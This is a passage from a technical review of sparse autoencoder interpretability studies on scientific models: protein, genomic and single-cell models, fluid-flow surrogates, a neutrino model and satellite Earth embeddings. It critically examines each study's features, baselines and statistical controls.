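The most ambitious protein dictionary so far belongs to ESMC, a family of models from Biohub, the non-profit research organisation that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg started. The largest model has 6 billion weights and 80 layers, according to Biohub's *ESMC 6B*. Its main SAE reads layer 60 and has 16,384 features, with 64 active on each amino acid. Language-model agents described all of them. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, name the language model as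 GPT-5 and list the categories:

| Category | Features |
|---|---|
| Structural motifs | 3,096 |
| Sites that bind other molecules | 2,984 |
| Domains | 2,254 |
| Membranes | 1,938 |
| Disordered regions | 1,431 |
| Catalytic function | 1,189 |
| Interaction sites | 1,003 |
| Unusual amino acid composition | 967 |
| Chemical modifications | 698 |
| Repeats | 284 |
| Sequence motifs | 269 |

That leaves 271 features for everything else, less than 2% of the dictionary. The remainder is probably this small because a language model that has to describe a feature will nearly always produce something, not because biologists have a name for nearly everything the model being studied represents.

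*RumiFold* (2026), a study of a language model that takes ESM-C vectors as input and also folds proteins, applied a stricter labelling rule to SAEs of the same size and sparsity. A feature got a label only if it matched one of about 9,000 Swiss-Prot concepts well enough. This rule labelled 13.7% of the features, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled features detect a protein family or domain, and are active on a few amino acids of each member. The share of features confirmed this way is far lower than the share with descriptions, but the two shares measure different things, and a feature with no Swiss-Prot match may still have a good description.

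Feature splitting also affects the descriptions. In an example from Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*, a larger dictionary replaces a single feature for metal-binding sites with separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops.

Biohub has used the dictionary to build the ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins that biologists can search by feature. To compare features, it offers a rescaled strength:

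s = (z / z_max) × log(N/n)

Here z_max is the highest strength the feature reached, N is the number of proteins in a large reference set, and n is the number of those proteins on which the feature was active. A feature found in half of all proteins gets a weight of 0.7, and one found in 1 in 10,000 gets 9.2, so rare features count for much more in a comparison. Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* promises connections between proteins that a sequence search would miss. But many rare features probably belong to single protein families, and a sequence search might find the matches based on those anyway.

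### Predicting what an enzyme does

Biologists sort enzymes into seven classes and many subclasses by the reaction each one speeds up. Hu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the ESMC features of 3,894 microbial enzymes to predict which of 161 subclasses each enzyme belonged to, and tested it on another 974.

| Method | First guess correct | Correct within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
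| Short sequence fragments | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp (most similar known protein) | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| Which SAE features are active | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| Active features and their strengths | 85.6% | 90.5% |

BLASTp, the protein version of BLAST, found no similar protein for 123 of the test enzymes, and these count as errors. For the others, its first guess was right about 92% of the time. The features are therefore most useful for the 123 enzymes without a match, where the classifier's five guesses included the right answer 62.1% of the time. In a harder test, Hu and colleagues held out a whole subclass and had the classifier predict only the broad class. Its accuracy was 47.7% with the features, compared with 26.6% with sequence fragments and 14.3% for guessing.

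Hu and colleagues report a five-guess accuracy of 88.5% for the features. This is inconsistent with their results for enzymes grouped by similarity to the training set, which average about 70% when weighted by group size.

The study also lacks an important baseline, the same classifier applied to ESMC's raw activation vectors. Without it, the results show that ESMC contains information about enzymes, but not that the SAE improves access to it. Adams and colleagues' comparison suggests that the raw vectors might work about as well.

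The SAE adds an explanation for each prediction. The description of the most informative feature for hydrolases, which use water to break chemical bonds, mentions the arrangement of amino acids central to many of these enzymes. This match is encouraging, but the feature removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty over whether an enzyme is a hydrolase, so it explains only a small part of a prediction. The match may also be partly circular. If the agents that described the feature could look up the proteins it responds to, they would naturally give a feature common in hydrolases a hydrolase description.

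### Features for pairs of amino acids

A network that predicts a protein's shape has to represent which parts end up close together. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) applied Matryoshka SAEs only to the language model that supplies ESMFold's input, to find features at several scales. The part of such a network that works out the structure is harder to study because it often has a vector for every pair of amino acids, which means 90,000 vectors for a protein with 300 amino acids.

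Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, found a way to avoid a separate list of features for each pair. Their host model, Boltz-2, predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together. PairSAE condenses the pair vectors into a short summary for each amino acid and encodes it together with that amino acid's own vector. It then uses the resulting strengths h to reconstruct both. For the pair of amino acids i and j, the reconstruction is

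ẑᵢⱼ = Rhᵢ + Chⱼ + b

where R and C hold each feature's direction when its amino acid is first or second in the pair.

This keeps the list short, but it loses information about who is paired with whom. Suppose a protein has four cysteines, amino acids that can link up in pairs, and that 1 is bonded to 2 and 3 to 4. The formula gives

ẑ₁₂ + ẑ₃₄ = ẑ₁₄ + ẑ₃₂

because both sides equal Rh₁ + Rh₃ + Ch₂ + Ch₄ + 2b. On average, then, the reconstructions of the bonded pairs are identical to those of two pairs with no bond. A feature can mark an amino acid as part of a bond, but the reconstruction can't show which partner it has.

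Within that limit, the features match known biology well. A feature for these cysteine bonds had an F1 of 0.79, and one for the active site of proteases, enzymes that cut proteins, had an F1 of 0.93. Of the UniProt concepts tested, 29.1% had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 in the better of two layers. The baseline scored 0.8%, but it used neurons from a different model, ESM-2, and Boltz-2's own neurons would have been a fairer comparison. The gap could come from the SAE, the pair vectors, or Boltz-2's training on structures.

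A feature that seems to detect bonds between cysteines might respond mainly to cysteine itself. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026), which studies the part of ESMFold that predicts the structure, checks interpreted features for this problem by controlling for amino acid identity. The control matters because even a model with shuffled weights yields features for single amino acids, as Simon and Zou found.

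Migliorini and colleagues also used their features to predict Boltz-2's estimates of how tightly a small molecule binds. A set of 291 features explained about 53% of the variance in those estimates. Most of the ten most influential features were active on the small molecule rather than the protein. UniProt doesn't annotate small molecules, so these features remain unnamed.

### Putting the labels into training

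All of these studies train the SAE first and look for labels afterwards. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, bring the labels into training. They reserve some features for chosen concepts, such as zinc binding, and leave the rest free. A classifier learns from annotated proteins to predict each concept:

p = σ(W(x − b) + c)

The encoder for the reserved features then uses the same directions W, and training can change only their length. If the classifier gives a concept a probability above 0.5, ProtSAE raises that feature's strength to at least the average of the free features. Otherwise the SAE tends to ignore the reserved features and rely on the free ones. The loss adds two terms to the reconstruction error:

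L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁L_labels + λ₂L_rules

The last term penalises violations of known relations between concepts, for example that everything that binds zinc also binds a metal.

Liu, Lei and colleagues report that the reserved features match biological concepts better than ordinary SAE features do, with little loss in reconstruction, and that they can be used to steer a protein model towards a chosen function. This helps someone who wants to control zinc binding reliably, because an ordinary SAE may split that concept across several features or mix it with other concepts.

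Because ProtSAE trains some of its features on annotations, a match between those features and the annotations means little, as with the prostate features that Zafeiriou and colleagues named through extra training. If an ordinary SAE learns a zinc feature without being trained to, that is a small discovery about the host model. ProtSAE's zinc feature is a linear probe built into an SAE. It shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that zinc binding is one of the model's natural units. Comparing the two kinds of SAE by how well they match annotations also favours the one that trained on annotations. Only ProtSAE's free features, which aren't tied to annotations, can still reveal something nobody listed in advance, and they have the same problems as the features of any other SAE.

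### When nothing matches

A feature without a label may be noise, new biology, or, as is often the case, known biology that the database leaves out. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short motifs in complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding motifs in the laboratory is slow. Swiss-Prot also has no label for the spiral structure that feature 8386 in the InterPLM dictionary responds to, although biologists already know the structure.

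Other features are harder to interpret. One feature found by Adams and colleagues helps predict that a protein sits in a membrane, yet it responds mainly to long runs of alanine, and nobody knows why these would help the prediction. Adams and colleagues suggest that it could reflect a bias in the training data, a flaw in the SAE or in ESM-2, or an unknown mechanism. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of small antibodies, found features that mark both known stabilising amino acids and new candidates. It also reports that interpreting features still depends heavily on experts.

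More automation may not solve this. James Fraser, a biophysicist who was not involved in Gujral and colleagues' study, told Lius in *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* that "we've got AI interpreting AI" and that it is very hard to work out what the features reveal. *AI for Biologists* (2026) compares learning biology from such data to deciphering an extinct language, with no living speakers to confirm the grammar. Biologists are slightly better placed, because they can change an amino acid and measure what happens, but each feature needs its own experiment and a dictionary can have thousands of unlabelled features.

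### Genomes

Genomic language models process DNA, which has only four letters and far fewer labels per letter than a protein. The best-known SAE for these models is the one for Evo 2, which was trained on genomes from across the tree of life. Its feature 19746 responds to prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome.

*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this feature on other genomes. In some, it was active cleanly over the prophages, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing, was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2. This is a good result for a single feature that nobody trained to find prophages, but its performance varied enough between genomes that a few well-chosen examples could be misleading.

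*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* uses a broader set of 55 tests based on annotations of the human genome. SAE features were more interpretable than Evo 2's raw activations in 42 of the tests, and 26 of those 42 had an F1 above 0.7. Results were better for features from middle layers and for SAEs trained on longer stretches of DNA and a mixture of species. A poor match with human annotations may therefore come from the SAE's training data rather than from Evo 2.

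Programs that look for large changes in a person's DNA often report changes that aren't there. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* trained SAEs on Evo 2's activations for the DNA on either side of each reported change, then checked which features were more common around real changes and which around false ones. A feature that marks the kind of DNA that causes errors can help tell the two apart, even if it doesn't represent any biology.

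### Single cells

Single-cell models take as input a list of the genes in one cell, with a measure of how active each one is, rather than a sequence. These measurements depend not only on the cell but also on the laboratory, the equipment and how much genetic material the machine read.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* examined three such models, scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer, and found features for both biological and technical signals. Technical differences can make two cells of the same type look different. Changing the technical features reduced these differences while preserving the main biological signal. This approach requires the biological and technical signals to be separable, which they wouldn't be if one laboratory supplied all the healthy cells and another all the diseased ones.

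*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. It labeled each feature by checking whether the 20 genes that activated it most strongly were unusually common in any known pathway or group of genes. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's got at least one label, including features for cell division and DNA repair.

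Kendiukhov used 18 separate dictionaries for Geneformer, one for each layer, and chose to give each four times as many features as the layer's 1,152 dimensions. He adds up the features from all 18 to conclude that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70. That ratio mostly reflects the design of the study, since 18 times four is 72.

He also removed 50 well-labelled features one at a time. The median effect on genes that fitted the label was 2.36 times as large as on other genes. Some of this difference is expected, because each label comes from the genes on which the feature is strongest, and removing a feature has the most effect where it was strong.

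The most informative test used experiments in which biologists turned down one gene at a time. Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If a model has learned which genes a factor controls, turning down the factor's gene should specifically change the features linked to those genes. This happened for only 3 of 48 factors. If each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, two or three factors would be expected to pass by chance.

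Kendiukhov then retrained the SAE on cells from several tissues, in case the original cells were too uniform, and the number rose only to 5. He concludes that the limit lies in the models rather than the SAEs. Genes that work together tend to be active together, and a model can learn this from the measurements without learning which gene controls which. The labels don't show which of the two a model has learned, because a group of genes that are merely active together will match a pathway just as well as a group that control one another.

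## What happens in models of fluids and particles?

The equations of motion for fluids are known, so researchers can calculate an exact quantity at every point and moment and compare a feature with it, without needing a catalogue of labels. Particle physicists can make similar comparisons because detector simulations record the true direction of every particle. Using exact quantities avoids disputes over labels, but the matches can still be misleading.

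### Enstrophy in Walrus

Walrus, a 1.3-billion-weight transformer from the research group Polymathic AI, predicts how fluids and similar materials move. Its training data covers 19 physical scenarios. In *Sparse probes and murky physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald studied it on one of the simplest, a two-dimensional shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other at different speeds. The boundaries between the layers become unstable and roll up into vortices.

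They trained an SAE on block 20 of Walrus's 40 blocks, where each of 32 × 32 patches of the flow has 2,816 numbers. The dictionary has 22,528 features, with 32 active on each patch. Nobody can inspect that many maps by eye, so Rosenfeld and Sonnewald ranked the features by how well they followed enstrophy, the total squared vorticity of the flow:

E = ∫ |ω|² dx, where ω = ∂u_y/∂x − ∂u_x/∂y

The vorticity ω measures how fast the fluid spins at a point, and u_x and u_y are the two components of its velocity. Because ω is squared, clockwise and anticlockwise vortices both add to the total.

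For each feature, they added up its strength over all patches at each time step, then calculated the rank correlation between this total and enstrophy. The best feature reached 0.85. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times, which gave a significance threshold of 0.30. About 10% of the features, or more than 2,000, exceeded it. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 6%.)

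When so many features pass, passing says little about any one of them, and Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that enstrophy doesn't single out the features that matter. The equations suggest a reason. In a two-dimensional flow with no outside forcing, where fluid that leaves one edge re-enters at the opposite one, enstrophy changes at the rate

dE/dt = −2ν ∫ |∇ω|² dx

where ν is the viscosity. The right-hand side is never positive, so enstrophy falls throughout the simulation. Ranking the time steps by enstrophy therefore just puts them in reverse order, and any feature that fades steadily will have a rank correlation near 1, whatever it represents.

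Shuffling single time steps doesn't protect against this, because it breaks up the trend, just as it breaks up storms in weather data. When Rosenfeld and Sonnewald repeated the ranking with the rate of change of enstrophy, the best correlation was 0.50, barely above a threshold of 0.48.

A stricter test would compare different places at a single moment instead of different times. A feature that represents swirling should be strongest on the patches with the most enstrophy, and fading with time would not help a feature pass. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald overlaid maps of features and enstrophy but judged the match by eye.

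### Features that come and go

In those maps, ten leading features looked much alike at time step 15 in the reference simulation and in another with a fifth of the viscosity. Feature 7090 covered one set of layers, and feature 8245 covered the layers in between. This resembles GraphCast's separate features for wet and dry regions.

The agreement didn't last into the later snapshots, possibly because the flows still resemble their striped starting conditions at step 15 but later develop their own vortices. A feature for stripes would then recur early and disappear. This doesn't explain everything, because Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also found that vortices of similar shape didn't consistently activate the same features. A third simulation showed little coherent activity at any time.

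Walrus's forecasts also contain errors that are invisible on a map but appear in the energy spectrum, which shows how much of a flow's energy is in structures of each size. Size is expressed as a wavenumber, which is higher for smaller structures. After a single forecast step, the predicted flow had too little energy at wavenumbers of about 8 to 15 and too much above 15, so Walrus was producing too much fine structure.

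Enstrophy magnifies errors of this kind because energy at wavenumber k contributes to it in proportion to k². Energy at k = 30 counts nine times as much as energy at k = 10. The ranking used the enstrophy of the exact simulation, so a feature that perfectly tracked the enstrophy of Walrus's own forecast might have scored slightly lower. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald tried to link the errors to changes in which features were active but conclude the relationship is still unclear.

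They also can't rule out that the SAE, the ranking or the choice of a single layer caused the confusing results. Walrus does seem to represent vorticity somewhere, since Fear, McCabe and colleagues (*Physics Steering*, 2025) created and removed vortices in the same kind of flow by editing the model's last block without an SAE.

### A feature that may be a clock

A trend in time may also explain the best match in another study with exact solutions. *PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) trained SAEs on physics-informed neural networks, which take a position x and a time t and output the solution of an equation at that point. The training of these networks penalises any violation of the equation.

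In one of Patil and colleagues' six test problems, a wave moves to the right at a speed of 30, so the exact solution depends only on x − 30t. The network's solution had an error of about 95%, yet one of its features had a correlation of 0.951 with x − 30t, the highest in the study. The researchers conclude that the network had learned the basic structure of the equation without being able to solve it.

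The feature may only be tracking time, one of the network's two inputs. Positions in this problem cover a range of 2. If the simulation lasts one unit of time, 30t covers a range of 30, so x − 30t and −30t have a correlation above 0.99. Comparing points at the same time would show whether the feature responds correctly to position.

The study's control results are also less favourable than its abstract suggests. Patil and colleagues removed features and measured how much of the domain contained 80% of the resulting change. They expected features that matched a physical quantity to have more concentrated effects, but on four of the six problems, control features with similar average strength had more concentrated effects on average.

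### Vortices behind a cylinder

*Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders* (Hu and Liu, 2025) studies a surrogate, a network used in place of a slow fluid simulation, that forecasts the flow around a cylinder. The network works much like GraphCast. Nodes on a mesh exchange messages nine times, and a decoder converts each node's 128 numbers into a velocity.

The SAE has 1,024 features. The nodes where its leading features were most active were compared with the 10% of nodes with the highest vorticity, giving an F1 score of 0.60. Picking the nodes with the longest activation vectors scored 0.55. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, scored 0.49, and random nodes scored 0.09.

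The SAE's advantage over vector length is small, and it disappeared when Hu and Liu chose the leading features by a different criterion. The most active nodes were on the cylinder's surface, where friction also produces high vorticity. Part of the match may therefore come from features that mark the cylinder rather than the vortices behind it.

In a later study of the same surrogate, *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization in Graph-Based CFD Surrogates*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) test whether the features can control those vortices. A cylinder sheds vortices from alternate sides, and they travel downstream in a regular pattern, so the velocity at any fixed point behind the cylinder rises and falls in a cycle, which here lasts about 24 frames. The phase is how far the flow is through this cycle.

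A surrogate can predict vortices with the right shape but at the wrong phase. If its cycle is 1% too long, its forecast will be a third of a cycle late after 33 cycles, and an engineer who compares it with live sensor readings would see large errors.

### Rotating a pair of features

A single oscillating feature can't determine the phase, because it passes through most values twice per cycle, once while rising and once while falling. Two features a quarter of a cycle apart can. If their strengths, measured from their averages, are a = r cos θ and b = r sin θ, they define a point on a circle. Rotating that point by an angle φ gives

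a′ = a cos φ − b sin φ = r cos(θ + φ)

b′ = a sin φ + b cos φ = r sin(θ + φ)

This moves the oscillation forward by φ and leaves its size r unchanged.

To find such pairs, Hu and colleagues averaged each feature over the mesh and estimated its phase with a Hilbert transform, a standard tool for oscillating signals. They kept pairs that oscillated strongly, at nearly the same frequency and about 90 degrees apart. Each feature is a map that changes with time, so they broke it down into eight spatial patterns and rotated the strengths of those patterns. Eight numbers per pair described the rotation angle, which could vary smoothly over time. The surrogate's weights stayed fixed.

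The task was to shift the flow by eight frames, a third of a cycle, over 120 frames. Hu and colleagues applied the same procedure to SAE features, PCA directions and the raw activations.

| What they edited | Squared error removed | Error removed behind the cylinder | Remaining error | Correlation with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features, rotated | 26.1% | 35.0% | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| PCA directions, rotated | 16.0% | 21.0% | 1.06 | 0.37 |
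| Raw activations, rotated | 4.1% | 7.5% | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| SAE features, constant added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.15 | 0.34 |

Hu and colleagues chose the number of pairs and one other setting on the same simulation they used for the final scores. This can't explain the SAE's lead, because even the SAE's worst setting removed 21.3% of the error, more than PCA's best. The comparison is more likely to be unfair because the SAE has 1,024 features to PCA's 128 directions, and so about 64 times as many possible pairs. Testing a random dictionary of the same size as the SAE's would show how much of the lead comes from what the SAE learned.

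The gain is also smaller than it sounds. The remaining error in the table is relative to the size of the target velocities, so predicting zero everywhere would score exactly 1. That would reduce the squared error by about 25%, nearly as much as the SAE did. The correlation is better evidence because uniformly weakening the flow wouldn't change it. It rose from 0.34 to 0.47, a real improvement but far from a good match.

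Simpler edits did worse. Multiplying the features by fixed factors more than doubled the squared error, and holding them at constant values made it about six times as large. Hu and colleagues conclude that the fixed edits common in language models don't suit oscillating systems. This is convincing for constant values, since a feature held constant can't oscillate, but less convincing for multiplication. A factor of 1 changes nothing, so a well-chosen factor should do no worse than no edit, and the fitting procedure probably caused some of the error.

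The target was the surrogate's own forecast, shifted by eight frames. Anyone who knew the size of the shift could match the target exactly by reading the forecast at a different time. The experiment therefore shows that the features give some control over phase, but not that they can correct a surrogate that has drifted from real measurements. It also covers only one flow and one shift size.

### Pulses of light in Antarctic ice

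The IceCube observatory is a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice fitted with light sensors. A neutrino that interacts in or near the ice can produce a flash, and physicists work out the neutrino's direction from the pattern of light. According to *IceCube – Neutrinos in Deep Ice* (2023), they need the direction partly to find the violent astrophysical sources that emit neutrinos.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies PolarBERT, a transformer that condenses all the pulses in an event into one vector of 256 numbers. A small output network computes the neutrino's direction from that vector alone.

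They trained the SAE on 750,000 of a million simulated events. It has 1,024 features, with 16 active on an average event, and explains 99.4% of the variance. Replacing the vector with its reconstruction changed the predicted direction by an average of 0.65 degrees, compared with 56 degrees for replacing it with the average vector. So if removing a feature doesn't change the predicted direction, poor reconstruction is not the reason.

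Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues searched for meaningful features in one set of events, scored them on another, and kept a third for experiments. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a feature is stronger on a random event with the property than on a random event without it. Guessing gives 0.5. They then controlled for nuisance variables by comparing only events with similar pulse counts, total brightness, numbers of reliable pulses and true directions.

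| Feature responds to | AUROC on new events | AUROC after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, clean events | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Clean events, more weakly | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Events made up mostly of auxiliary pulses | 0.84 | 0.85 |

An auxiliary pulse is one that no neighbouring sensor confirmed within a microsecond, so it is more likely to be noise. In a clean event, auxiliary pulses make up less than 5% of both the pulses and the light.

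Most of the 1,024 features matched none of the concepts tested, and some promising ones failed the controls. Among the events that most strongly activated feature 946, clean events were 15 times as common as in the whole sample. The successful bright-clean feature had about the same ratio, but feature 946 scored only 0.51 after matching. A researcher who looked only at the strongest examples could easily have accepted both.

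Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained three more SAEs. All four SAEs had a bright-clean feature, which passed every control in three of them. The auxiliary feature passed every control in only one. Broad families of features that rise or fall with the share of auxiliary pulses appeared in all four.

It is not surprising that PolarBERT represents these concepts, because its initial training included predicting an event's total light from this same vector, and its input marks which pulses are auxiliary. The SAE separated information that the training had encouraged the model to keep.

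### One vector, two outputs

The direction output hardly used these features. Removing the bright-clean feature changed the average direction error by 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated features that are active equally often. Copying the feature's values from clean events into noisy ones had no clear effect either. (An average change in error could hide shifts that help some events and harm others.)

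Removing one feature did increase the error substantially, by 11 to 15 degrees on clean events. Strengthening it also made the directions worse. The feature's average strength rises with brightness, but it barely separated bright events from dim ones. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that it helps keep the vector in its normal range and don't count it as a brightness feature.

They then trained a second output network on the same vector, without changing PolarBERT, to predict how large the direction error would be. This uncertainty output predicts

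l = log(1 + error in degrees)

so a change of M in l multiplies the quantity in brackets by eᴹ. Removing the bright-clean feature raised l by 0.31, which is a factor of 1.36.

| Features removed | Change in direction error | Change in 1 + predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean feature | +0.03° | × 1.36 |
| 194 features that fall as auxiliary pulses increase | −0.02° | × 2.2 |
| 135 features that rise as auxiliary pulses increase | −0.01° | × 0.92 |

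The effects on the uncertainty output had the same sign in all four dictionaries and were larger than those of matched controls. They also make physical sense, because a bright, clean event can come from any direction but its direction is easier to work out. Removing the evidence that an event is clean should therefore increase the predicted error without changing the predicted direction. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues expected this result and treat it as a check that their method can find features a model uses.

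The uncertainty output is useful because most direction estimates for this dataset are poor. PolarBERT's average error is 59 degrees, and *Neutrino Fingerprints* (Verbeken, Tori and Ginis, 2026) reports 1.10 radians, or 63 degrees, for a different network on events from the same public collection. Keeping the 20% of events with the lowest predicted error reduces PolarBERT's median error from 51.3 degrees to 3.2 degrees, whereas keeping the brightest 20% reduces it only to 20.2 degrees.

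This selection doesn't use the SAE, though. The uncertainty output is computed from the original 256 numbers, and a simple linear regression on them did equally well. The bright-clean feature is active on only about 14% of events, so it can't be used to rank the rest. The idea that the vector held unused information about data quality came from the SAE, which also partly explains what the new output relies on.

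### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from which layer each study examined. In PolarBERT's second layer, one feature identified the depth of an event in the ice with an AUROC of 0.986, but no feature in the eighth and last layer passed the tests for depth. The Walrus study examined only one of the model's 40 blocks, so it could easily have missed a clean vorticity feature in another block. There are also 20 more blocks between its features and the forecast, while the cylinder and neutrino studies examined vectors that the output networks use directly.

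The test cases also differ in difficulty. The flow behind a cylinder repeats, so a feature can keep the same role throughout the test. A shear flow turns from stripes into vortices, and a feature suited to one stage may be useless in the next. Neutrino events are separate from one another, so a shared trend over time can't create a false match.

The neutrino study tested the meaning of its features most strictly. Its matching method could be adapted to Walrus by comparing flows at the same time step but with different enstrophy, which would remove the shared trend. Hu and colleagues didn't need to name their features, because they selected them by how they oscillated and judged them by their effect on the flow. This directly tests whether the features control the flow, but it is only weak evidence of what they mean.

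Rosenfeld and Sonnewald didn't remove or change any features, so their study can't show whether Walrus's forecasts depend on those that track enstrophy. Walrus predicts velocity, pressure and the spread of a dye-like tracer, and a feature could matter for one of these but not the others, just as the bright-clean feature matters for a neutrino's uncertainty but not its direction.

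## What do the features of satellite embeddings show, and how much comes from sparsity alone?

Many researchers who map crops or forests now start from Earth embeddings rather than satellite images. An Earth embedding is a vector that summarises what satellites recorded at one place. Google's AlphaEarth provides 64 numbers for every 10-metre pixel in a given year, and Tessera provides 128. A mapmaker can train a small model on the embeddings of a few labelled fields and then apply it across the world.

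AlphaEarth was trained to reconstruct many records of a place, including radar, temperature, elevation and labelled maps, from the 64 numbers that represent it. Tessera was trained to produce nearly the same vector from two random samples of a pixel's images from one year. A feature that matches a land-cover map is less surprising in AlphaEarth, because its training included labels.

### Corn, soy and fire

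One number in an embedding can be informative without having a single meaning. *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface* (Young and Keshav, 2026) gives an example from Iowa, where the 47th number in the Tessera vector separates crops well. Among the 2% of pixels with the lowest values, 93% are corn, while 68% of the pixels in the highest 2% are developed land.

Each region has its own TopK SAE, usually with 1,024 features and 16 active on each pixel. In the Iowa SAE, feature 904 is active on 40% of a test area about 11 km across, and 91% of those pixels are corn. Farmers there often alternate corn and soy, and the features follow the crop, not just the location of the field. On pixels that switched from corn to soy between 2020 and 2021, the share on which the corn feature was active fell from 82% to 5%, while the soy feature's share rose from 5% to 83%.

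The features offer a modest gain over the raw embedding values, and their main benefit is that they don't need retuning for each area. Across 100 areas of the Corn Belt, the features had median F1 scores of 0.91 for corn and 0.92 for soy. The best raw values scored 0.92 for corn and 0.90 for soy when the researchers chose a new cut-off for each area, and 0.90 and 0.87 with one fixed cut-off.

Young and Keshav used timing to find features for fires and other disturbances. For each year, they subtracted a feature's average strength on undisturbed pixels from its average on nearby disturbed pixels. They kept features for which this difference was small before the event, large in the expected year or two, and much smaller by the third year. Thirty-two features met these criteria for California's 2021 Dixie Fire.

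They then tested such groups of features on events they had not used to select them, including fires, storms, landslides, forest clearing and new reservoirs on six continents. In 85% of cases, the difference was largest in the expected period. The rate ranged from 62% for Australian fires to 100% for landslides, compared with typical rates of 14% to 46% for random groups of features.

Timing is a good test because a feature that tracked pine forest or south-facing slopes would also differ before the fire. The European storms Xavier and Friederike struck in November 2017 and January 2018, and the damage from both showed most clearly in the 2018 embeddings. Storm Vaia struck in October 2018, after the growing season, and the signal from its damage mostly peaked in 2019. The features seem to respond to the first growing season after the damage. They don't identify its cause, and couldn't distinguish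 wind or beetle damage from logging, which leaves a similar surface.

Removing the 32 fire features from the embeddings lowered a linear probe's accuracy at finding burned land by 19 percentage points but barely affected probes for slope direction or tree cover. Some loss was likely, since the researchers had chosen these features because they separated burned from unburned land in the same area.

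A feature may be missing because of the embedding rather than the SAE. For 21 small, quickly healing fires in the southeastern United States, the same selection yielded 15 features in Tessera and none in AlphaEarth. The raw embeddings show the same difference. After such a fire, the distance between burned and unburned land rose to a median of 1.56 times its earlier maximum in Tessera, but only 1.09 times in AlphaEarth. AlphaEarth does, however, separate corn from soy better than Tessera. Young and Keshav suggest that AlphaEarth smooths over brief events because it also draws on neighbouring times, but with only two models they can't isolate the effect of training.

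The random groups in this study came from the same trained dictionary, so the comparison shows that the selection found the right features, but not that finding them required a trained SAE. Applying the same selection to 1,024 random directions might also produce a group that responds to fire.

### One dictionary for the whole world

Benson and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with random ones, though not on fires. They trained three kinds of SAE (ReLU with an L1 penalty, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on 2024 embeddings from land worldwide. They judged each SAE by how well it reconstructs the embedding with a given number of active features, over what distances its features vary, and how many known concepts each feature matches.

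With 16 active features, BatchTopK left 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, while the first 16 principal components left 30%. Much of this advantage comes from choosing different features for each pixel. The variance left unexplained by principal components fell to 12% when the 16 largest of all 64 were chosen separately for each pixel.

The typical BatchTopK or Matryoshka feature has 23% to 32% of its variance within a 640-metre patch, compared with 9% for a raw number, which is consistent with the features' shorter correlation lengths. The strongest features are still largely regional. In the Matryoshka SAE, six features account for 40% of the total squared strength, and most of them point roughly along a leading principal component. Since a feature's strength can't be negative, each of these covers only one end of its component, which usually corresponds to one part of the world.

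The researchers took their concepts from 14 published maps of subjects such as land cover, roads, soils and landforms, and sorted the maps' classes into 20 groups, such as water and cropland. As in the neutrino study, they scored each feature by AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5. A feature matched a group if it scored at least 0.65, or at most 0.35, on any class in the group. Low scores counted because a feature can mark a class by being inactive there.

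The typical raw AlphaEarth number matched 12 of the 20 groups, and the typical principal component matched nine. Most Matryoshka features matched far fewer, but only 8% matched exactly one group, as a clean, single-concept feature would, and 80% matched none. A feature with no match might represent something the maps leave out, or nothing a person would recognise.

The features that did match were also weaker detectors than the raw numbers. For each concept group, Benson and colleagues picked the matching feature and the matching raw number that responded to the fewest other groups. The features had an average AUROC of 0.75 on their own group, compared with 0.84 for the raw numbers.

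### Freezing the dictionary

The frozen-decoder baseline is a BatchTopK SAE whose dictionary is a fixed set of random directions. Training adjusts only the encoder, which learns when to use each direction and how strongly. If this baseline matches the score of an SAE with a trained decoder, that score doesn't depend on having learned the directions.

| AlphaEarth, 16 active features | Frozen decoder | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
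|---|---|---|---|
| Variance left unexplained | 22% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Live features | 974 | 973 | 672 |
| Live features that match at most one group | 89% | 94% | 88% |
| Map classes matched by some feature, out of 159 | 129 | 140 | 146 |

A feature is live here if it separates at least one class slightly better than chance. The last row uses a looser cut-off of 0.60.

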